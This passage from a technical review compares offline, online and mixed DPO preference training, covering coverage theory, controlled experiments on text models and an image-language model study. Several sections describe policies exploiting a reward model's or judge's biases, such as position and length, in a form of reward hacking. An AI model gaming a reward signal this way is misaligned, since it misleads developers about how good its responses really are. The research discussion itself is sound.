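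The theorems also assume that training on one response doesn't affect any other. Kim, Bai and colleagues tested this by training a language model for one step on a single pair of responses. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while the probability of an unrelated response hardly changed. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute partly to interference between similar responses.

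Similarity between answers can also make up for poor coverage, as Song and colleagues show with another three-answer example. Each answer has two features, with values (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C, and the true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, which would make C the worst answer.) The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10. The data compares only A and B, but the strength of the preference for B shows how much more the second feature is worth, so DPO can rank C higher still. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives C 99% of the time. B loses probability even though it usually won its comparisons with A, and it should, because C is better.

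Song and colleagues also simulated both situations. With 100 responses described by 16 shared features, and training pairs drawn from only 50 of those responses, DPO raised the probability of the best response although that response was not in the training pairs. With 500 unrelated responses, half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the half left out, however bad those responses were.

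A dataset may therefore need to cover only the features that matter to the annotator, rather than every possible response. This requirement is much weaker, but it is hard to check for a language model because the model learns its own features.

### Each round can improve the data for the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies how coverage changes during iterative DPO that uses $n$ new pairs in each round and keeps the original reference model throughout.

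Their main result applies to policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the reference model, are weighted sums of fixed features (up to a normalising constant). Let $r_k$ be an upper limit on the distance between the learned weights and the ideal ones after $k$ rounds. With high probability,

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{A}{n}\,C(r_k),$$

where $A$ collects several constants and $C(r)$ measures how poorly a policy at distance $r$ can cover the ideal one. As the policy gets closer, its samples become more informative, so the next round gets it closer again.

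Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the largest value the theory allows, and $A/n = 0.005$. From a starting distance of 3, the limit falls to 1.42, 0.29, 0.09 and 0.08 over four rounds. If the starting policy generates all four rounds' pairs in advance, the same formula gives 0.71. The on-policy gains level off because the annotator's choices are random, and only larger batches reduce that noise. Batches also have to be large enough at the start. With batches a sixth of the size, the limit after one round would be 3.48, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument would not guarantee any improvement.

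To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ideal weights, offline DPO needs at least about $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case, where $R$ is the starting distance and $C(R)$ reflects how poor the initial coverage is. On-policy DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ pairs, whichever is larger, so $C(R)$ no longer multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$. But both methods need about $C(R)$ pairs before they learn much, so on-policy sampling doesn't make up for a starting model that almost never gives a good answer.

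The offline figure is for pairs drawn from an especially unhelpful starting policy. A fixed dataset from a better source could have much better coverage. Kim, Yun and colleagues propose a method that draws half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to spread evenly over the features. It needs only two rounds, and the amount of data it needs doesn't depend on the starting policy's coverage. This is perhaps the closest theoretical support for mixed DPO, but ordinary preference datasets aren't designed this way. Computing such a design is impractical for text because it would mean solving a problem over all possible responses for every prompt.

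The analysis requires large batches, so it applies less well to online DPO that updates after every few dozen prompts. It also assumes that the annotator's choices follow the true preferences. If the annotator is biased, the policy converges on the annotator's preferences instead, and fast convergence is then no advantage.

Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three on-policy rounds. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate started at 32.0% and rose to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after each successive round, while three epochs of off-policy DPO reached 41.3%. The off-policy model scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, at 57.2% against 55.5%. The win rates are consistent with the direction the theory predicts, but three rounds are too few to test a rate of convergence.

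### Sampling better responses

Kim, Bai and colleagues also analyse a toy problem in which each prompt is a list of numbers, each response is a single number, and exactly one response is correct. The policy's responses follow a normal distribution, and the reward falls with the square of the error. After $t$ rounds of DPO, with the latest policy as the new reference model each time, the policy's average error has shrunk by the factor

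$$\frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2},$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the initial responses. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, the error falls to about 5% of its original size after one round and 0.5% after ten.

This result is weaker support for online training than it seems. The proof assumes that the data covers every response and that each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. Under those assumptions, a single offline round with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$ gives the same policy as $t$ online rounds. The repeated rounds help because each new reference model loosens the penalty for drift, not because the samples are fresh. Kim, Yun and colleagues warn against updating the reference model because, over many rounds, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward response. That does no harm if only one answer is correct, but it would be a poor outcome for open-ended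 conversation.

In the toy problem, Kim, Bai and colleagues compare ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of $K$ samples. Best-of-$K$ sampling increases the loss's curvature around its minimum, which generally speeds up learning, but only while the policy is far from correct. If the policy's average answer is off by three times the spread of its responses, and $K$ is large enough for one sample to land near the correct answer, the curvature is about five times what ordinary pairs give. Once the policy is nearly correct, the curvature is at most about three quarters of what ordinary pairs give. Extra samples should therefore help most on prompts that the policy handles badly.

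Their experiment with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave small gains. When the best of the model's own samples replaced the chosen responses in a dataset, the resulting policy beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, rising to 58.6% after a second round.

### Why would a judge trained on the same pairs help?

When a person or a stronger model judges the responses sampled during online training, each judgement adds information. The benefit of online training is harder to explain if the annotator is a reward model trained on the same pairs that offline DPO would use. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) points out that such a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the pairs and the starting model already do, and that sampling from the policy doesn't add any.

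They also prove that, whatever the dataset covers, RLHF and DPO produce the same policies if reward models and policies can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorems, in which RLHF has an advantage partly because the reward model's scores are limited but DPO's implicit reward is not.

Practice didn't match the proof. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, with the DPO loss in both arms and a reward model built from the same starting model and pairs. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst. They did this in a single batch, so the method is closer to one round of iterative DPO. GPT-4o compared the results with human summaries, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rates, over three seeds, were:

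| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Offline DPO, one epoch | 49.7% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% |

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model that recognises good summaries can be a simpler function than a policy that writes them, and neural networks tend to learn simpler functions from fewer examples. Training the reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Offline DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but are not optimal for any simple reward.

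To test this, they compared a small reward model with one the size of the 6.9-billion-parameter policy. The two were about equally good at picking the best of several summaries from the policy, which suggests that judging is simpler than writing. They then tried tasks on which judging should have no such advantage. With summaries of only two words, online training raised the win rate from 21.9% to just 23.2%. In another test, the reward was the overlap with a hidden human summary, so a perfect judge would have to know that summary and could copy it out. Online training brought no improvement there.

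Neither result rules out other explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better and coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap. In the overlap test, the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries, and a poor annotator would make online training useless whether or not judging is normally easier than writing.

Another of their experiments suggests that both mechanisms contribute. Offline DPO reached a 56.8% win rate on pairs written by the fine-tuned model and labelled by GPT-4o. Having a reward model rank new samples from the same fine-tuned model gave only 58.8%, but starting from the improved DPO model and ranking its samples gave 65.2%. The larger gain came when a better policy supplied the responses, as Kim, Yun and colleagues' theory predicts. It also required a reward model that could rank responses from a policy it hadn't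 been trained on. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

If this account is right, developers with little human preference data should use it to train a reward model whenever good responses are easier to recognise than to write.

### How much depends on the chosen responses?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* puts more weight on the quality of the chosen responses than on who wrote them. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

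$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

A response that makes up 4% of the chosen responses and 1% of the rejected ones has a ratio of four. Its weight relative to the reference model is multiplied by four when $\beta = 1$ and by about a million when $\beta = 0.1$. The formula treats $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ symmetrically, so it doesn't by itself imply that chosen responses matter more.

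The experiments are better evidence. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and responses that a reward model had sorted into five levels of quality. When the worst response was always the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the quality of the rejected response while always choosing the best one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

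The paper also analyses a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and only the rejected ones come from the current policy. For small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the loss for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A small $\beta$ keeps every pair's weight near one half. With equal weights, the pushes away from the policy's own samples cancel out on average, leaving mainly the push towards the chosen responses. In the paper's test, this form of online DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval and continued fine-tuning scored 35.8%. If good responses already exist, generating new rejected ones may therefore not be worth the cost.

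The result doesn't extend to ordinary online DPO, in which the policy writes both responses and the annotator chooses between them. With equal weights, each update raises the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself, much as reinforcement learning would. The chosen responses can also get better as the policy improves, whereas a fixed set of responses limits what the policy can learn.

### The case for offline methods

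*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges evidence that online training often gives better results, but argues that offline methods beyond DPO deserve more work. It traces some of DPO's faults to the DPO loss rather than to the fixed data.

Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve a policy on prompts where the reference model does badly without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal. Suppose people's preferences among three answers correspond to ideal probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference model already gives the answers in those proportions. With $\beta = 1$, DPO still changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. Hu and colleagues count this as damage because they define the ideal policy as one that reflects the spread of human preferences.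 A developer who wants the most popular answer every time might call it an improvement. Sampling the pairs online would not remove the effect, because RLHF's objective has the same optimum.

EXPO, a proposed alternative, needs no samples from the policy being trained. One version combines a loss on preference pairs with a penalty that rises when the policy gives low probability to responses from the frozen reference model. Developers can sample those responses once, before training.

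This penalty also fixes the problem in the first three-answer example. It equals the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the reference model's responses, so it is 0.92 for the policy that never gives C and 3.22 for the one that gives C 90% of the time. An offline method can therefore stop probability from shifting to responses outside the data, although it still has no information about whether any of those responses are good. In tests with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, EXPO had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, but those comparisons don't show whether it would match online training.

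### Assumptions that fail for real models

Most of these results rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single reward. Groups of people can have preferences that no such reward reproduces. If three annotators rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no true reward for the policy to converge on.

The fixed features in Kim, Yun and colleagues' proof are another idealisation, because training a language model changes its features. Their convergence rate may still be a reasonable guide when training changes the model only slightly, but the proof doesn't establish that.

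The assumption that training minimises the loss exactly is even less realistic. Preference datasets often contain one label per pair, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison. Hu and colleagues note that the exact minimum of the DPO loss then does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. Real DPO models stay near their reference models largely because developers use small learning rates and stop early, and most of these theorems account for neither.

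## Controlled experiments on text models

Experiments can measure how much online sampling helps in a real training run, which the theorems can't predict. For a fair comparison, the online and offline runs must differ only in where their responses come from. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a detailed attempt at such a comparison in 2024. Their models are small and old by today's standards, so newer experiments are a better guide to the size of the effect, but their tests still help rule out explanations for it.

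### A large model in place of human preferences

Online training needs a judge for new responses, and the people who labelled the original datasets are no longer available. Tang and colleagues therefore ran a simulation that treated a model's preferences as the truth. They used four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the human labels, then used it to relabel every pair.

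In the offline arm, a policy with 770 million parameters trained directly on the relabelled pairs. In the online arm, a proxy preference model of the same size first trained on those pairs, then judged new pairs sampled from the policy. Both arms therefore used the same information about the golden model's preferences. At the end, the golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline policy.

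The two arms also shared a loss. Comparing offline DPO with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, would change the loss and the data at once, and PPO is hard to run on fixed data. The IPO loss works with pairs from any source:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

(The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix implies the form above.) With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the gap between the log-ratios is 5, meaning the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have risen about 150-fold. A larger gap raises the loss. IPO therefore lacks DPO's tendency to keep pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, so any difference between the arms must have another cause.

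Because of over-optimisation, a comparison of final policies would depend on when each run stopped. Tang and colleagues instead plotted the win rate of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the starting policy, and compared the arms at equal divergence. They used one configuration for the online runs but pooled offline runs with different learning rates, values of $\beta$ and lengths, which should have favoured the offline arm. Online training still had a higher win rate at most levels of divergence and a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. The comparison didn't control for computation, however, and the online runs needed more.

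### The same responses in a different order

Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations. The most obvious is that the online policy produces a wider range of responses than the fixed dataset contains. To check this, they saved all 128,000 pairs from an online run (32 prompts a step for 4,000 steps), along with the proxy's labels. They then trained a second policy on these pairs in their original order, which should repeat the online run exactly. Its training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the original's for most of the run, and the final policy performed similarly. In earlier attempts, one or two missing batches had made the two runs diverge widely.

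They then shuffled the record and trained on it again from the same starting point. The prompts, responses and labels were the same, so coverage was identical, yet on most tasks the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training.

The order of the data doesn't change the minimum of a loss over a dataset, so the theorems that assume exact minimisation can't explain this result. The difference must come from the path that training takes. Online updates always concern the policy's current behaviour, but after a full shuffle, the policy trains on each pair an average of about 1,300 steps before or after the online policy generated it. As a result, many pairs early in the run compare responses that the policy can't yet generate, and many late in the run compare responses that it no longer generates.

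The exception was Chat Arena, where the shuffled run came much closer to the online one, so having the right responses may be enough for that task. Developers can't use this as a shortcut, because they would have to complete the online run to get those responses.

Two of the other tests also make coverage look more important than the main result suggests. One replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, to check whether the gap came from losses that make one response more likely and the other less likely. Ordinary offline training still fell behind online training on two of the three tasks, though not on Chat Arena, but the shuffled run matched the online run. A likely reason is that imitating a good response helps at any stage of training, whereas making a bad response less likely achieves little unless the policy is likely to give it.

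The other test used policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. As the policy grew, the best shuffled runs closed much of their gap with the online runs on two of three tasks, while ordinary offline runs caught up more slowly. The order of the data may matter less for today's larger models. Online training's advantage over an ordinary fixed dataset seems more likely to persist as models grow. However, the experiments did not go beyond 11 billion parameters, and the larger policies were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps.

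### Why better responses didn't rescue offline training

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the explanation was that the offline responses were not good enough. They replaced them with pairs of responses generated by the final online policy and labelled by the golden model. The offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point and still performed far worse than the policy that had generated its training data. IPO's theory predicts an improvement on the policy behind the data, but only if that policy could have generated any possible response.

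Other datasets used pairs with a larger difference in quality. In one, an online policy from step 800 wrote one response and the policy from step 4,000 wrote the other, which also worked poorly. Results were much better when the starting policy wrote one response and the step-800 policy wrote the other, although this dataset wasn't clearly better than the original one. The useful datasets all contained responses the starting policy might itself have given.

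The original dataset had this property because Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on both responses from every pair before any preference training. That made the "offline" data close to on-policy at the start of preference training. A developer who takes pairs written by other models and skips this step could see a larger gap.

### Ranking well and writing badly

Offline training teaches a policy to tell better responses from worse ones. Any policy can be used as a classifier by picking the response in a pair with the larger log-ratio $h_\theta$. Tang and colleagues asked whether the online arm did better because its proxy was a more accurate classifier than the offline policy.

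The proxy was the most accurate, agreeing with the golden model on roughly 70–90% of training pairs, while offline policies agreed on 60–70%. Online policies wrote the best responses even though they scored slightly below 50% on the same pairs, which is no better than guessing. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little relation to win rate.

This is possible because the loss depends only on the margin. Suppose a policy gives each response in a pair a probability of 4%, and training lowers the chosen one to 2% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but it writes the chosen response half as often, and 5.5 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody compared. Tang and colleagues found that the dataset's chosen responses became less likely in every arm, and that the fall was steepest in offline training.

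An online policy has little chance to become good at ranking a fixed set of pairs, because its output changes and new comparisons arrive soon after it learns to separate the responses in one batch. Its writing improves because training keeps moving probability towards those of its current responses that the proxy ranks higher. None of the policies, including the online ones, could rank their own samples significantly better than chance. If the golden model's preferences followed a single consistent order, an ideal policy would rank these samples perfectly, so all of these policies were probably far from optimal.

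The comparison between the proxy and the policies wasn't quite even, because the proxy read both responses together, while a policy scores each one separately. Tang and colleagues suggested repeating it with a reward model that also scores one response at a time. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* includes such a test, in which the reward model and a policy trained with the DPO loss started from the same model and used the same pairs. The reward model still classified held-out pairs more accurately than the policy and was better at picking the best of many sampled summaries. Ranking accuracy therefore seems to matter a great deal for an annotator, even though it is a poor predictor of how well a policy writes.

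Tang and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling itself is the key factor, while Swamy and colleagues attribute the benefit of online training to judging a response being easier than writing one, as described earlier. Swamy and colleagues also trained on progressively smaller fractions of their preference data. The online advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points, and offline training showed no sign of catching up even with the full dataset.

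### How old can the responses be?

The shuffled run is an extreme case. Tang and colleagues also tried milder shuffling, and performance dropped only when the shuffling became substantial.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, varied the age of the responses more directly. They trained Pythia models on summarisation for 256 steps, with a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The policy generated responses for $N$ batches at a time and trained on all of them before generating more. With $N = 1$, every response came from the current policy. With $N = 64$, the policy generated new responses only four times, so the method was effectively iterative DPO.

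PPO did best with fresh responses but lost much of its performance as $N$ increased. Online DPO tolerated high $N$ best, and was the only method that still learned reasonably well at $N = 64$. Larger policies also tolerated high $N$ better. A 410-million-parameter policy did clearly worse at some of the higher values of $N$, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy got its worst result at $N = 64$, and even that was close to its best. Using a larger reward model didn't have the same effect.

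The difference in timing helps reconcile these results with the failed shuffle. At $N = 64$, responses are about 32 steps old on average, or an eighth of the run. Full shuffling moves them by a third of the run on average, and about half of the pairs come from later policies than the one being trained.

Supervised fine-tuning on the better of two samples performed poorly with old responses in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, although it had held up when Tang and colleagues shuffled the data from an online run. The shuffled data included good responses from the end of the run, whereas old samples come only from earlier, usually weaker versions of the policy. A policy that imitates old samples therefore does worse than one trained on newer ones.

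### From offline to online on Llama 3.1

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested the whole range from offline to online training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model that generates the responses receives the trained weights every $s$ updates. In the offline arm it never receives new weights, but the responses still come from the initial policy and are ranked by the same annotator as in the other arms. This makes the offline arm a stronger baseline than training on a dataset of other models' responses.

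The experiments used two kinds of training task. For maths problems, a program checked the final answer against a known one. For general requests, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT, an eight-billion-parameter reward model called Athene ranked the responses. Performance on general requests was tested on AlpacaEval, with its correction for length, and on a similar test called Arena-Hard. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the responses.

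| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval (GPT-4-1106) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4-1106) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| New weights every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – | – | – |
| New weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
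| New weights every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

Offline training helped everywhere, and refreshing the responses helped more. On maths, a generator 100 steps out of date worked as well as a current one. On general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable with their settings, but refreshing every five or ten steps gave most of the benefit of online training. The exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where the run with $s = 10$ recovered only about 40% of the gap between offline and online training. With GPT-4-1106 as judge, the figure was over 90% for the same models.

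The experiments also included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. GRPO scored close to online DPO on maths. On general requests, it scored somewhat lower on three of the four measures and higher on the other. Changing the loss therefore made less difference than replacing old responses with newly sampled ones.

Both halves of the experiment have confounds. In the maths runs, the online and semi-online arms updated the reference model along with the generator, but the offline arm did not, so part of the five-point advantage on Math500 could come from updating the reference model. Online training with the original reference model went badly, as described earlier, so the experiment has no working comparison in which only the responses differ.

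The runs on general requests kept the reference model fixed in every arm, but they used only 1,000 prompts. At 32 prompts a step, a run of 1,500 steps goes through them 48 times. The online policy generates new responses on every pass, while the offline policy keeps learning from responses from the original model. With a million prompts and a single pass, the gap between the two might be smaller.

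Online training on maths also had the side effect of making the policy's next-token probabilities much more concentrated, which leaves less variety for later sampling. Entropy, the usual measure of this variety, didn't fall in the offline run, but it was measured on the unchanged generator, so it doesn't show whether the policy's entropy changed. Adding a reward for variety to the training objective didn't reliably solve the problem.

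### When fixed pairs work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that on-policy responses were the worse option for some models. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2 with DPO for two rounds. In each round, a model trained either on fixed pairs from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models, or on pairs of its own responses, sampled just before the round. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair. The prompts were the same throughout. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, in per cent.

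| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the fixed pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from the fixed pairs, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own. But after Zephyr had trained on the fixed pairs, its own responses worked much better than the fixed pairs did.

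Sun, Li and colleagues explain this with two stages of alignment. In the "preference injection" stage, a model has learned too little about the annotator's preferences to produce useful examples, and diverse data from other sources helps most. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the model already writes decent responses and gains more from high-quality ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF, so it would start in the later stage. The coverage theory of Kim, Yun and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since on-policy sampling needs a great deal of data when the starting policy rarely gives a good answer.

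The change in answer length also fits this account. Zephyr's answers averaged 824 characters before this training. Training on the fixed pairs raised the average to 1,903, while training on its own samples raised it only to 1,278. A model that writes short answers will seldom sample a long, detailed one for the annotator to choose. AlpacaEval's length correction should stop Zephyr from scoring higher merely by writing more, but longer answers can also contain more useful information.

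Sun, Li and colleagues trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3 to separate the effects of quality and diversity from the effect of who wrote the responses. These pairs were better than the fixed pairs but less diverse. They added 5.4 points at the start and 8.6 after a round on fixed pairs, compared with 5.6 and 12.5 for Zephyr's own samples. Quality and diversity therefore explain much of the pattern, although the four-point difference in the second round suggests that who wrote the responses may also matter.

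The diversity measure is the difference between the log-probabilities a model gives to the two responses in a pair, so it doesn't directly measure how varied the responses are across a dataset. A pair could score highly just because one response is in a style the model would never use.

The first-round result with Llama-3's responses resembles Tang and colleagues' failed attempt to train on pairs generated entirely by a strong online policy. In both cases, good responses from a single outside source did little to improve a weaker starting model.

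### Locating the boundary between the stages

Sun, Li and colleagues wanted a way to choose the data before training. They start from an ideal distribution, in which the ratio between two responses' probabilities matches the strength of the annotator's preference between them. Good training pairs should look as if they came from this distribution. Nobody can calculate the distribution, but one can ask whether the fixed responses or the policy's own samples are closer to it.

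If the two sources write very different text, each gives its own responses higher probabilities than the other's. The question then reduces to whose responses the annotator prefers:

1. Take two of the policy's responses and two fixed responses to the same prompt.
2. Ask the annotator to compare each of the policy's responses with each fixed one, which makes four comparisons.
3. Repeat this over many prompts and calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win.
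4. If the share is below one half, use the fixed pairs. Otherwise, sample from the policy.

With 2,000 prompts, the test needs 8,000 comparisons and takes an estimated 3.2% of the compute for one epoch of DPO. The share was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. After training on fixed pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 0.66, in line with the reversal in its results.

Across the three models above and two more, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. This count overstates how reliable the test is, because nine of the cases involve Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia, whose win rates never reached 10%, and some of the differences are a fraction of a percentage point. The test failed on Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Zephyr's share was 0.58, but the fixed pairs improved the model by 8.5 points, while more of its own samples improved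 it by only 5.5.

The test failed more seriously with SLiC-HF, another preference loss. Llama-3 had a share of 0.66 after training on fixed pairs, so the test indicated switching to on-policy data. Training on that data cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas a second round on fixed pairs left it at 28.2%. The test compares the quality of two data sources but can't predict whether training on either one will be stable.

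A model's stage also depends on the dataset and annotator, as Sun, Li and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler reading of the test is that developers should use whichever responses the annotator prefers. Only Zephyr moved from one stage to the other during training, and the models differ in size, family and earlier training, so the evidence that on-policy data can be the wrong choice for a weak model is stronger than the evidence for two general stages.

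### When the judge is a model

Almost all of these results depend on models to label the training pairs, to evaluate the trained policy, or both.

| Experiment | Annotator during training | Final judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues | 770M preference model | 11B golden model |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, summaries | Reward models from 410M to 2.8B | 6.7B reward model |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, general requests | Athene, 8B | GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o |
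| Lanchantin and colleagues, maths | Answer checker | Answer checker |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | PairRM, 0.4B | GPT-4-1106 |

A golden model makes over-optimisation visible, because the experimenters know the "true" preference and can see when the proxy departs from it. But a golden model may be easier to imitate than people are. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the golden model and the proxy belong to the same model family, and the golden model's labels don't conflict as those of a group of annotators would. A proxy trained on human labels might be less accurate, which would reduce the benefit of online training by an amount this design can't measure.

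Online policies quickly exploit an annotator's biases. Tang and colleagues' preference models were slightly biased towards one position in the pair, even though the order was randomised during training. The online policy could easily exploit this, so they had to run each comparison in both orders. In Lanchantin and colleagues' runs, Athene gave higher scores to longer responses, and the policy's answers grew longer. They chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward and used a length-corrected AlpacaEval score, but these corrections can't remove a preference for style or confident tone that Athene and GPT-4 might share.

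A model's win rate can also rise while its performance on other tasks falls. Lanchantin and colleagues' online run on general requests lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. They don't report Math500 accuracy for the offline run, so online sampling may not be the cause.

The maths results avoid most of these problems because a program checks each answer against a known one. Online training beat offline training by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on NuminaMath, compared with 20 to 30 points on AlpacaEval. The tasks and scales differ too much for this difference to show that a model judge inflated the AlpacaEval gain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also evaluated policies without GPT-4o, by measuring how well each one fitted the human preference data while staying close to the reference model. A round of online DPO improved that measure too.

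*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO improved EuroLLM-9B more than online DPO did on Danish tasks. The same external reward model, Skywork, scored the responses for both methods. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and maintained that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and fluctuated more.

*CroCo* attributes this result to a feedback loop in online training, in which the policy keeps producing responses that the reward model overrates. In offline training, the reward model scores a fixed set of responses once, so no new overrated responses enter the training data. This explanation is plausible, especially if Skywork is less reliable in Danish than in English, but the comparison covers only one model and doesn't test the explanation directly. *CroCo* also cites a proof that online DPO reduces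 to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. As the previous section explained, that proof applies when the chosen responses are fixed, but in this experiment the policy wrote all 16 candidates for each prompt.

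## Offline, online and mixed DPO on the same image-language model

Online training did better than offline training in most of the text experiments, with exceptions such as the Danish test in *CroCo*. Amirloo and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an image-language model and found that the result depended on the dataset. With pairs from the POVID dataset, offline DPO did better on POPE and object recall, while online DPO did better on general conversation. With pairs from RLHF-V, online DPO did better on almost everything.

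### The design of the comparison

Earlier studies of preference training for image-language models often introduced a new dataset while also changing the base model or training method, so it was hard to tell which change had caused an improvement. Amirloo and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6-7B throughout and trained it on each dataset in three ways. The offline arm used the dataset's own response pairs. The online arm kept only the prompts and images, for which the policy generated two new responses and LLaVA 1.6-34B picked the better one. The mixed arm used a pair from the dataset or a new pair with equal probability.

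The annotator was instructed to prefer the response with fewer hallucinations and more helpful information about the image, with hallucination as the first criterion, and to explain its choice. In one example, the question was how many people were in the pool, but the picture showed a surfer in the sea. The annotator chose the response that corrected the mistake over the one that accepted it.

For each method, the researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes, numbers of epochs and values of $\beta$, and reported the best result. The listed values allow 432 combinations for DPO, though the researchers may not have tried them all. This search gives each method a fair chance, but because there are eight test scores, which result is best depends on how much weight each score gets.

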